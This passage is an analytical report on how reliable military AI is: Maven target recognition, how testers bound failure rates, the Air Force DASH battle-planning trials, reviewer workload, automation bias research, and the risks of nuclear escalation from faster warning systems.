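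Maven's first published accuracy figure was about 80%, for identifying people, vehicles and types of building in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the algorithm achieved this a week after combat trials began in the Middle East in December 2017. Kraus describes worse results from the early trials in Somalia, where special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

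Both figures could be correct, since accuracy can be high when precision is low. The operators also had a reason to persist, because during one live raid the algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that developers had trained the program to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle, and that it did well in those conditions. When testers asked it to find several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right 25% of the time. But Simpson said "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

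Simpson considered the program's confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. If a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a commander using the earlier threshold of 0.90 should at worst break even. But if only 25% of the nominations are correct, the average strike does net harm equal to 6.5 times the good done by a correct one. The threshold would give no protection, because the program would score its mistakes as highly as its successes.

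The cause is common in military work. Defense One points out that developers of self-driving cars can easily photograph pedestrians from every angle, whereas pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, which help only if they resemble what the sensor will record.

In the best-known comparison with people, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT* (York, 2024). York doesn't say how many images the testers used, how long the soldiers had, or how well the soldiers did in snow. The figures also leave out false positives, such as a tractor mistaken for a tank.

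Whether 60% is good enough depends on the task. Suppose analysts have time to look at only a tenth of the available imagery. If they identify 84% of the tanks in it, they find about 8% of all the tanks. Software that scans all the imagery finds 60%, or 30% in snow. The software is therefore far better than the analysts for a first search, even in snow, provided that its false positives don't overwhelm them. But 60% would be well below the reliability needed to choose what to attack without a further check.

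In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) argues that caution about computer vision is out of date. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that studies satellite imagery, calls the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. Companies already use it to run logistics, monitor farmland and steer vehicles. She also says that armed forces often hold AI to a higher standard than human analysts. But she accepts that targeting is harder than general analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while a targeting officer may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. Targeting therefore requires detailed labels, which developers must keep updating because enemies modify their vehicles and use camouflage.

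Her argument fits the search task better than the targeting task. A Ukrainian weapon maker quoted by Air Force Times makes a similar distinction, saying that autonomous targeting works in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". He sells such weapons, so he has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

Maven has probably improved since 2024. CSIS writes that by all accounts its performance has "improved dramatically", but gives no error rate. Outsiders have few ways to find one. Kraus reports that Maven's budget is classified and that the programme has for years been exempt from requests under the US Freedom of Information Act. The Pentagon may have much better accuracy figures than the public does, but some figures are hard for anyone to obtain, such as the share of real targets that the software misses in combat.

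### How testers estimate a limit

Suppose a system passes *n* trials without failing. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For small *p* the answer is very close to

*p* = 3 / *n*.

This is the source of the earlier figures of 300 clean trials for "under 1%" and 3,000 for "under 0.1%".

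Each failure raises the number of trials needed. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a system that fails twice needs about 630 trials to support "under 1%". Good systems can also fail the test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A system needs a true rate of about 0.1% to pass three times out of four.

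The trials have to be independent, and images from the same flight are not. Suppose a tester has 300 frames, 30 from each of ten flights, and the correlation between results from the same flight is 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics treats these frames as only about 19 independent trials. If the system has no failures, the tester can then claim a failure rate under about 15%, not under 1%.

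Results from one theatre may also be a poor guide to reliability in another. Suppose 300 desert trials without a failure support a failure rate under 1%, and the army then moves to a country where a fifth of the images show snow. Without any trials in snow, the tester can't rule out that the system fails on every snowy image, so the highest overall failure rate consistent with the evidence is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 21%. Thirty trials in snow without a failure would lower the bound for snowy images to 10% and the overall bound to about 3%. Thousands more in the desert would only lower the overall bound to about 20%.

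Old test results are weaker evidence after a model is updated, because the new version may fail on images that the old one recognised. Testers can rerun the old images, but if developers used those images to fix faults, good results on them no longer show how the system will perform on new ones. To support a failure rate "under 0.1%" within Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, testers would need to run 100 new independent trials a day with no failures.

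Judging the reliability of autonomous boats requires knowing the number of trials as well as the number of failures. In 2025 Reuters described two accidents during US Navy tests off California. In one, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, an autonomous boat stalled and a second ran into its side and over its deck. Reuters attributed the problems to both software failures and human error.

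Two accidents in 1,000 hours of sailing would support an upper limit of about 0.6 accidents per 100 hours, while two in 100 hours would support a limit of about 6. Without the number of hours, the accidents show that the boats could fail dangerously in 2025, but not how often. The first accident also suggests that testers should count time under tow, when a crew might assume that the software is not in control.

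### How AI compares with safety standards

Engineers in other dangerous industries have agreed on scales for acceptable failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, sets four safety integrity levels. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the range of acceptable failure rates at each level for equipment that operates only on demand, such as an emergency brake. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the upper end of each range.

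| Safety integrity level | Failures per use | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1% to 10% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | 30,000 |

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares these levels with the best image classifiers of the time. The classifiers' first guess was right in somewhat under 90% of cases, which falls short of level 1. When they could make five guesses, at least one was right in more than 90% of cases, which is enough for level 1. Maven's failure rate on tanks in 2024 was 40%, four times the 10% that level 1 allows. The soldiers it was compared with had a failure rate of 16%, which is also too high for level 1.

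For equipment that runs continuously, the standards limit failures per hour, and the gap is far wider. Lohn calculates that a camera system processing ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, which is the lowest level set for aviation software.

That comparison is too harsh in one respect, because misreading one frame doesn't have to cause a wrong strike. The software can wait for several frames to agree, although the frames will often share the same error. Lohn notes that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts if the parts are independent. They can also lower the requirement by letting a person intervene or by restricting where the system operates. In the car industry's version of the scale, two independent parts at the second-lowest level can together meet the highest level.

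The standards may also be too lenient for weapons. Lohn cites examples from aviation that place missile-launch software in the top two levels and weapons-targeting software in the next two. Those levels mainly reflect the danger to the aircraft and the people on board. A targeting error may kill people on the ground without harming the aircraft, so an aviation rating is a poor guide to how accurate a target recogniser should be.

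Researchers disagree about whether AI reliability should be compared with human performance. Lohn observes that image classifiers already outperformed people on a standard test in 2020, and that industries designed their safety procedures over a century around fallible humans. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reject the comparison because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander choosing between analysts and software has to compare them, but equal error rates don't mean equal risk, because copies of one model make the same mistakes, while analysts mostly make different ones.

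Lohn also questions the common claim that AI works well within its limits and collapses outside them. He tested five image classifiers on 1,000 photographs damaged in ten ways, such as blurring and darkening, at ten levels of severity. Accuracy mostly fell gradually as the damage increased. All five classifiers were less accurate with many small patches over the image, which Lohn likens to snow, than with one large patch covering the same area. This may partly explain Maven's trouble in snow, although a lack of snowy training images could have the same effect.

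A gradual decline is safer than a sudden collapse, but it is harder for operators to notice. If accuracy drops from 90% to 80% over an afternoon of worsening weather, there is no single moment when the crew would know to stop trusting the system. Software that detects unfamiliar images can help by handing the decision to a person or another sensor. Lohn points out that this doesn't work when there is nobody to take over, as on a drone that has lost its radio link. Before approving such a drone, testers need to measure both how well it detects unfamiliar images and how well it performs on them.

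### Testing, certification and delay

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The office independently judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work. With fewer staff, the office can't watch as many trials, though the armed services have their own test units.

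The services also learn too little from each other's trials. According to CSIS, GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors and command systems across the armed forces. Maven is now a central part of that plan. The Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals and tracked progress towards them, and GAO noted a "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". Units may therefore have to rediscover faults that others have already found, such as a recogniser that fails in snow.

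Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose a stricter route to approval. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-point readiness scale designed mainly for hardware. A target recogniser can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in the field, then fail on images unlike those it learned from. Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, would add five gates that every AI system has to pass:

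- Its behaviour stays within commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement.
- Test results justify confidence in it, including results under stress.
- Someone is accountable for it and monitors it after fielding.
- Its training and test data suit the mission.
- Its operators understand what it can and can't do.

The second gate could require thousands of simulated missions or test cases. Browne and Bailey concede that this costs money and can delay deployment, but they think the delay is worthwhile because failures in combat can be so damaging.

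Khlaaf and Myers West add that the tests have to match the use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. Similarly, a language model's score on general puzzles is weak evidence of how well it will select targets. They also argue that elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable, because AI companies have an interest in the answer.

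Pierson raises the best objection to a long approval process, which is that it can make a system less reliable. If officials approve one fixed version of a model, it becomes outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. Suppose a model has an error rate of 4% when it enters testing, and the rate rises by half a percentage point a month. After six months of testing, it enters service at 7%. Suppose instead that developers update the model every month without testing. This keeps the rate at 4%, except that one update in 20 is faulty and raises it to 50% for that month. The average is 6.3%, slightly better than 7%, but in a month with a faulty update half of the nominations would be wrong.

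Quick tests of each update do better than either. If the tests catch four out of five faulty updates, and the unit keeps the previous month's version each time they catch one, the average error rate is about 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but testing each update has a clear advantage when the enemy adapts quickly and most faults show up in a short test. It is less effective against rare faults, which only thousands of trials would reveal.

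The US Army has tested Maven in roughly this way. Probasco reports that testers and evaluators attended the Scarlet Dragon exercises with soldiers and developers, and that the exercises served as repeated operational tests while the system was still changing. Practice ranges can't reproduce every theatre or an enemy's deceptions, so such tests need new images from wherever the system is in use.

Commanders can also limit a system to conditions in which testers have measured its reliability. Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours narrow uses in which operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the result should look like. Narrow uses require fewer kinds of trial, and operators are more likely to notice when the system has exceeded its limit.

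## How accurate are fast AI planning tools, and can people catch their errors?

Planning an attack is a much broader task than recognising a tank, and operators have less intuition for what the right answer looks like. In US Air Force trials in 2025, AI tools wrote plans in seconds, and the best tool made fewer errors than military staff working on the same problems. The Air Force hasn't published how many of the tools' errors people caught. Experiments with students and members of the public suggest that people miss many of a machine's errors, and a larger share when errors are rare.

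### The DASH trials

The Air Force calls these trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams came to Las Vegas for about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets during a fight.

DASH-1, held in April 2025, examined which actions toward an object, from attack to rescue, are possible, permitted and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force account, describes two phases. American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then worked through a similar one with software from four companies and a military coding team. With the software, the average decision took one seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems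 as people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error".

Because the battle managers used the software only in the second phase, some of the gain may have come from practice. The official account is also unclear about whether "on par" refers to the number of errors or the error rate. If it refers to the rate, the number of invalid solutions tripled along with the number of valid ones.

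In DASH-2, in July, the tools had to choose the best weapon for a target that staff had already identified. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools produced 400 times as many plans per second. They delivered a set of options 120 times faster. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team running the trials, put the difference at only 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure might be lower partly because it is an average that includes slower tools, but neither officer explained his method.

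The two officers also described accuracy differently. Claude said that some of the tools' plans weren't completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in certain weather. Ohlund said that the software's error rates were similar to those of people, and Henley repeats the claim in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Both officers can be right if people also made many errors. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. If that rate had applied to both people and software, about one of the people's three plans and three of the software's ten would have been invalid.

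That company could have made more than 90% of its recommendations valid by correcting a single algorithm. At least 20 of every 100 recommendations therefore failed for the same reason. Comparing the tool's recommendations with each other would probably not have revealed the problem.

In the autumn, DASH-3 covered whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, refuelling and jamming that an attack needs. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British staff took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were valid.

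### Was the DASH-3 comparison fair?

The scenarios favoured the software over the staff. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports several caveats from Ohlund. The problems ranged from a standard airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting, and the organisers chose them to take people outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The networks and performance data that battle managers normally use are classified, so participants used unclassified substitutes. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under pressure people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48% figure therefore reflects stressed people doing unfamiliar work, and is little evidence of how experienced planners perform in their usual job.

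The best tool also relied on its developers, who had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat some of this work whenever the information changed. If that took eight hours and the tool then wrote 100 plans, the preparation would add about five minutes to each. If the situation changed after ten plans, the preparation would add 48 minutes to each, more than twice as long as people needed to write one.

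The Air Force compared its best tool with human plans in general and didn't publish the other tools' scores. Picking the best of several scores exaggerates the winner's quality, because the winner was probably also lucky. If seven tools each had an 85% chance of producing a valid plan and each wrote 30 plans, the best score would average about 93%. That much luck can't explain a lead of 49 percentage points, but the winner will probably do somewhat worse next time.

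Another reason for caution is that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 was about weather, so DASH-3 may have tested a known weakness less thoroughly. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (made-up outputs), but a plan can be wrong without them, for example if it uses a real sensor that can't see through cloud.

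Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and errors were independent, it would get all 13 right 67% of the time. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The official account omits how many plans were judged, who judged them, and whether the judges knew which ones came from software. DASH-3 is still decent evidence that software can outperform people at applying 20 pages of new data within minutes. A fairer test would use planners who know the problem and have their normal data, and would score all the tools.

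### Trials in 2026

In a May 2026 trial called MASH, the Air Force linked tools in chains of three. The first tool proposed actions against an object, the second matched weapons to those actions and the third wrote the courses of action. Different companies built the tools in each chain. An error in the first tool can pass through the other two, so if each tool is right 90% of the time, the chain may be right only 73% of the time.

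DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying early results showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. He gave no accuracy figures. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the tool. By then, the team had also had another week of practice.

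Sochia's estimate is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1, and both are far below the 400-fold figure for DASH-2, probably because the two lower figures include the time people spend reading and deciding. That human work probably takes up most of the roughly ten minutes each task still requires, so a commander who wants more speed will be tempted to cut it.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) records another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley's longer account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, includes no speed or error results, but it reports that the problems are becoming more ambiguous and may have no perfect answer.

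Such problems make accuracy harder to define. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, points out that the best available plan can still fail, and that a successful plan may have rested on a chance pattern in the data. Judges can check whether an aircraft has enough fuel for its route, but they can't check in the same way whether the enemy will react as the plan assumes. A high validity score may therefore mean only that a plan is feasible.

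### How many reviewers would a force need?

Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If a person spent one minute on each, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. The general rule is

reviewers needed = proposals per hour × hours per check.

With 6,000 proposals an hour and one-minute checks, that is 6,000 × 1/60, or 100 reviewers. Ten-minute checks would require 1,000.

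Even these figures are too low, because they leave no slack. In standard queueing theory, if proposals arrive at random and checks vary in length, a single reviewer who is busy 80% of the time keeps the average proposal waiting four times as long as the average check takes. At 95%, the wait is 19 times as long. With ten-minute checks, a workload increase of less than a fifth therefore raises the average wait from 40 minutes to more than three hours. Staff facing such delays will probably start checking less carefully well before anyone decides they should.

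A battle manager needs only one good plan for each problem, not 300. The DASH-2 software ranked its proposals by how well they fitted the commander's intent, so a reviewer can start at the top and stop at the first valid one. If 70% are valid, this takes an average of 1.4 checks per problem, or about 29 checks for 20 problems. At one minute per check, one person could do that in half an hour.

This works only if the plans fail independently. If the software has misread the weather, all 300 plans for a problem may be wrong, and the reviewer would reject one after another. A sensible rule would be to stop after about three rejections and plan by hand.

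Ranking also gives the software more influence. A person who looks at only the top three of 300 plans sees 1% of them and can't know whether a safer plan was ranked 40th. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says a person "in the loop" helps to build the decision, while a person "on the loop" makes the final choice after the computer has sorted and prioritised the recommendations. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but has much less to judge in the second.

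Filtering removes proposals that break a fixed rule, such as one for a flight beyond an aircraft's range. Suppose 1,800 of 6,000 proposals are invalid, and a filter removes two thirds of these along with 5% of the valid ones. The share of invalid proposals falls from 30% to 13%, but checking the remaining 4,590 proposals would still take more than 76 hours. Filters also miss errors their designers didn't think of, which may include Claude's subtle ones.

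Sampling takes the least time. A reviewer who checked 100 random proposals out of 6,000 could estimate an error rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points. This shows whether the tool is currently working well, but it would catch very few bad plans because 98% of proposals go unchecked.

Each accepted target nomination leads to a separate strike, so, unlike with plans, finding one good nomination doesn't remove the need to check the next. At 500 targets a day, the upper end of the reported pace in Iran, checking each for 30 minutes would take 250 hours, or about 21 people on 12-hour shifts. A large force can staff that, so a high tempo doesn't by itself rule out careful review. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would be much harder to review this carefully, since it would need 500 people checking at any moment.

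### Do reviewers notice errors?

Having enough reviewers helps only if they know what to look for. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. A tool can suggest a satellite or Navy destroyer he might not have considered, but he would also have trouble seeing what is wrong with the suggestion. The same problem affects DASH-3. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but people who didn't know enough about jamming to plan with it would have trouble spotting a jamming error in the software's plan.

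Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes this worse. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments showed that it was wrong and the students knew the instruments were always correct.

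In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how a robot's advice affected people's decisions to kill in a simulation. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images without its mark, identified it from memory, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). About 70% of the initial choices were correct, but only about half of the final ones were.

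People are sometimes right to change their minds when an adviser disagrees with them. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an adviser 90%, and they judge independently. When they disagree, the adviser is right 79% of the time, so the person should usually accept its answer. If the adviser guesses at random, it is right in only 30% of disagreements. Holbrook's participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but not that its answers were worthless. The experiment therefore shows how readily people defer to a machine whose accuracy they don't know. An operator whose tool has never been tested in local conditions is in the same position.

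In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who defers to AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then offered them advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn didn't assign people to levels of knowledge, so something else about these groups may explain the pattern. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a short introductory course will make soldiers more careful.

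All three experiments used students or members of the public, and nobody's life depended on the answer. Trained staff may check more carefully, but they have less time and may have learned to trust the system, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had. A similar experiment with battle managers, using planted errors and realistic time limits, would be a better guide than any of these.

### Trusting too little

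Operators can also reject good advice. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was more reliable than they were. Those who learned why it might make mistakes trusted it more, including when they shouldn't have.

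The mission determines which mistake matters more. Suppose 90 of 100 target nominations are correct, and a sceptical reviewer rejects five of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 correct ones. The reviewer has blocked more correct nominations than wrong ones. But if a wrong strike does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the scepticism is still justified, because it prevents 45 units of harm and gives up nine of benefit. The same nine mistakes would be catastrophic for an air-defence crew, because each would mean dismissing a real missile.

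The DASH accounts present growing trust as a success. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH-3, said that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools because some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions" that she could build on. Working this way is a reasonable safeguard, since she has to read a draft to finish it. But trust is useful only when it matches accuracy, and rising confidence doesn't show that operators rejected the plans they should have. In DASH-2 the software often gave reasons for its rankings, which also made battle managers more confident, but reasons can make a wrong recommendation more convincing too.

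### Does better software make review worse?

Pfaff discusses an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People stay alert when they use an unreliable system, but when a system rarely fails, they stop paying attention and their own skills fade.

Research on visual search supports part of this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for objects in images resembling airport baggage scans and varied how often a target was present. The first two columns of this table give their results. The last column is only an illustration, because it applies the same miss rates to a different task, finding errors among 1,000 AI proposals.

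| Share of cases with something to find | Share of those that people missed | Errors that would get through per 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 |

People missed a much larger share of rare targets, as Zerilli's argument predicts. But on these numbers the more reliable system is still clearly safer, because it makes fewer errors for people to miss, so far fewer would get through in total.

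The argument is stronger if the force behaves as the law of stretched systems predicts and raises its output from 1,000 proposals to 10,000, because 30 errors then get through instead of 16. The argument also holds if commanders remove reviewers who seem to find nothing, or if the remaining errors are more serious than the ones developers have fixed. A force can avoid much of this danger by limiting the number of proposals and keeping its reviewers in practice.

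### Remedies and their cost in time

The simplest remedy is a minimum review time. Requiring five minutes for each of 500 targets a day would take 42 hours of staff time, which four people could provide. The five-minute delay makes little difference when the target is a building, but is sometimes too long when it is a moving launcher. A five-minute review is impossible when an incoming missile is 90 seconds away. A minimum time also doesn't ensure careful review, because a reviewer can approve a nomination at a glance and then wait for the five minutes to pass.

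A better form of human review makes people form their own view before they see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with AI advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the AI's reasons did, but they didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. A targeting staff that decides first loses much of the time the software saves, so this approach makes most sense for strikes where civilians may be present.

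Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, say that someone able to verify a result independently must do so. In their example, software marks a site as hostile because it resembles sites from earlier conflicts, but a person who knows the area might recognise that civilians now use it for deliveries. As with an outdated database entry, the reviewer needs a separate source. Getting one may take seconds if it is on file, or hours if a drone has to fly to the site. Supplying the evidence isn't enough, though, since the students in Skitka's study had reliable instruments and still followed the computer. A display could require the reviewer to record what the second source shows before approving the nomination.

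Systems that abstain when unsure can save time overall. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) proposes common rules for a force and its allies. They could act immediately on a high-confidence identification, but would send a medium-confidence one to a human reviewer and gather more information on a low-confidence one. Suppose that of 1,000 identifications, 600 are high confidence, 300 medium and 100 low. If each check takes ten minutes, reviewing only the medium-confidence ones takes 50 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000.

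The weakness of Kreps's proposal is that nobody checks the high band. If 1% of those nominations are wrong, six errors get through. If 75% are wrong, as with the overconfident Air Force program, 450 get through. The proposal is therefore safe only where testers have measured the tool's calibration in the conditions where it will be used, and even then a force should check a sample of the high band. Stadelmann and colleagues add that good methods for measuring uncertainty need more computing power, are often missing from commercial products and still leave some confident errors.

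Kreps also wants every recommendation recorded with its time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence. This takes almost no time during an operation and lets investigators reconstruct a mistake afterwards. She suggests giving several units identical inputs to see whether one approves what another rejects. These are policy proposals, and she reports no trial of them.

Training operators on a tool's known failures takes time before the fighting rather than during it. In a small experiment, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated control system with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The training has to keep up with the software. If a new model arrives every 30 days, operators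 may be watching for faults that developers have already fixed instead of new ones.

Stadelmann and colleagues would go further and have each team train with its own AI system, which developers would then adjust to suit that team. Members would learn where the system tends to fail, and taking an active part would keep them from approving its output mechanically. The researchers call the idea of individual systems speculative. It would also be expensive to test, because results from one team's version might not apply to another's.

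Armed forces could test how well any of these remedies works by copying airport security, where software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice. If a targeting staff planted 50 wrong nominations among 1,000 and the reviewers caught 40, their measured catch rate would be 80%, and the true rate would plausibly be between about 67% and 89%. The planted cases would add about 5% to the workload. They would have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the staff would need a dependable way to keep any that reviewers approved from reaching a pilot.

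## Do faster systems make escalation more likely?

A wrong target nomination that reviewers miss usually leads to one wrong strike, but in a crisis between nuclear powers, a single mistake could start a war. Faster systems make such mistakes more likely when they leave people less time to check, but they can also give earlier warning. Almost no evidence comes from real crises, so the argument rests on near misses, theory and games.

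Speed can contribute to escalation, meaning a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict, by three routes:

- Leaders act on a false alarm. They need more time between the warning and the response, to compare the warning with another source.
- Two automated systems react to each other. Commanders need a pause between one exchange of fire and the next, to find out what the other side intended.
- Software gives advice that favours force. Staff need more time while they draw up the options, to add the ones the software left out.

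### Acting on a false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later said he doubted the alarm because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds. The usual explanation is that the satellites detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which resembled rocket exhaust.

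Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted Oko, the Soviet early-warning system. That is hard to know, because Petrov could not order a launch and his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But he had only minutes to decide, and he relied on knowledge about how wars start that was not built into Oko.

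Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train an AI version on simulated attacks, since there are no real ones. A government that trusted the system might also employ fewer watch officers, or the officers might defer to it because of automation bias.

A simple calculation shows how much the time for checking matters. Suppose a country receives two serious false warnings a year, and each has a chance *q* of being unresolved when leaders have to decide. If they act on every unresolved warning, the probability that they act on at least one in ten years is

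1 − (1 − *q*)^20.

This is about 2% if *q* is 0.001 and 18% if *q* is 0.01. To connect *q* with time, suppose staff are equally likely to resolve a warning in any given minute and take two minutes on average. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Minutes available for checking | Chance a warning stays unresolved (*q*) | Chance of acting on a false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 0.001 | 2% |
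| 11.5 | 0.003 | 6% |
| 9.2 | 0.01 | 18% |
| 6.9 | 0.03 | 47% |

Losing a third of the time raises the ten-year risk from 2% to 18%, and losing half raises it to 47%.

Real warnings vary in how dangerous they are. If 19 of the 20 have a *q* of 0.001 but one, during a crisis, has a *q* of 0.1, the ten-year risk is about 12%, most of it from that one warning. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when each side was ready to believe the worst of the other.

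### Can AI buy time for checking?

Horowitz argues that software that recognises a launch sooner could restore some of the time leaders lose to faster missiles. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, likewise expected that automation, used well, could make nuclear operations more reliable and allow more time in a crisis.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking an AI system's warning of a missile attack may use up the time the system saves. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Even a very accurate system will occasionally report an attack that isn't happening, and the consequences of believing it are so serious that staff would have to check every warning. Checking is slow if they can't see why the system raised the alarm.

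Which side is right depends on whether AI detection gives leaders more time than staff lose interpreting its output. Suppose leaders have 9.2 minutes and AI detection gives them another 4.6. If staff need an extra 2.3 minutes to interpret the output, 11.5 minutes remain and the ten-year risk falls from 18% to 6%. If they need an extra 6.9 minutes, only 6.9 remain and the risk rises to 47%. Amoroso and colleagues don't estimate the time gained or the time lost, so they show that the gain could disappear but not that it will. Staff already have to verify warnings from today's systems, so only the additional checking should be subtracted from the time gained.

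More false alarms could also cancel the gain. If the AI system left leaders the full 13.8 minutes but produced ten times as many serious false warnings, the ten-year risk would return to 18%.

The gain also depends on how much officers trust the software. Horowitz expects people to trust new technology too much at first and then too little. Once trust has fallen, officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false warning. He adds that a little distrust may still be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

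### Machines that react to each other

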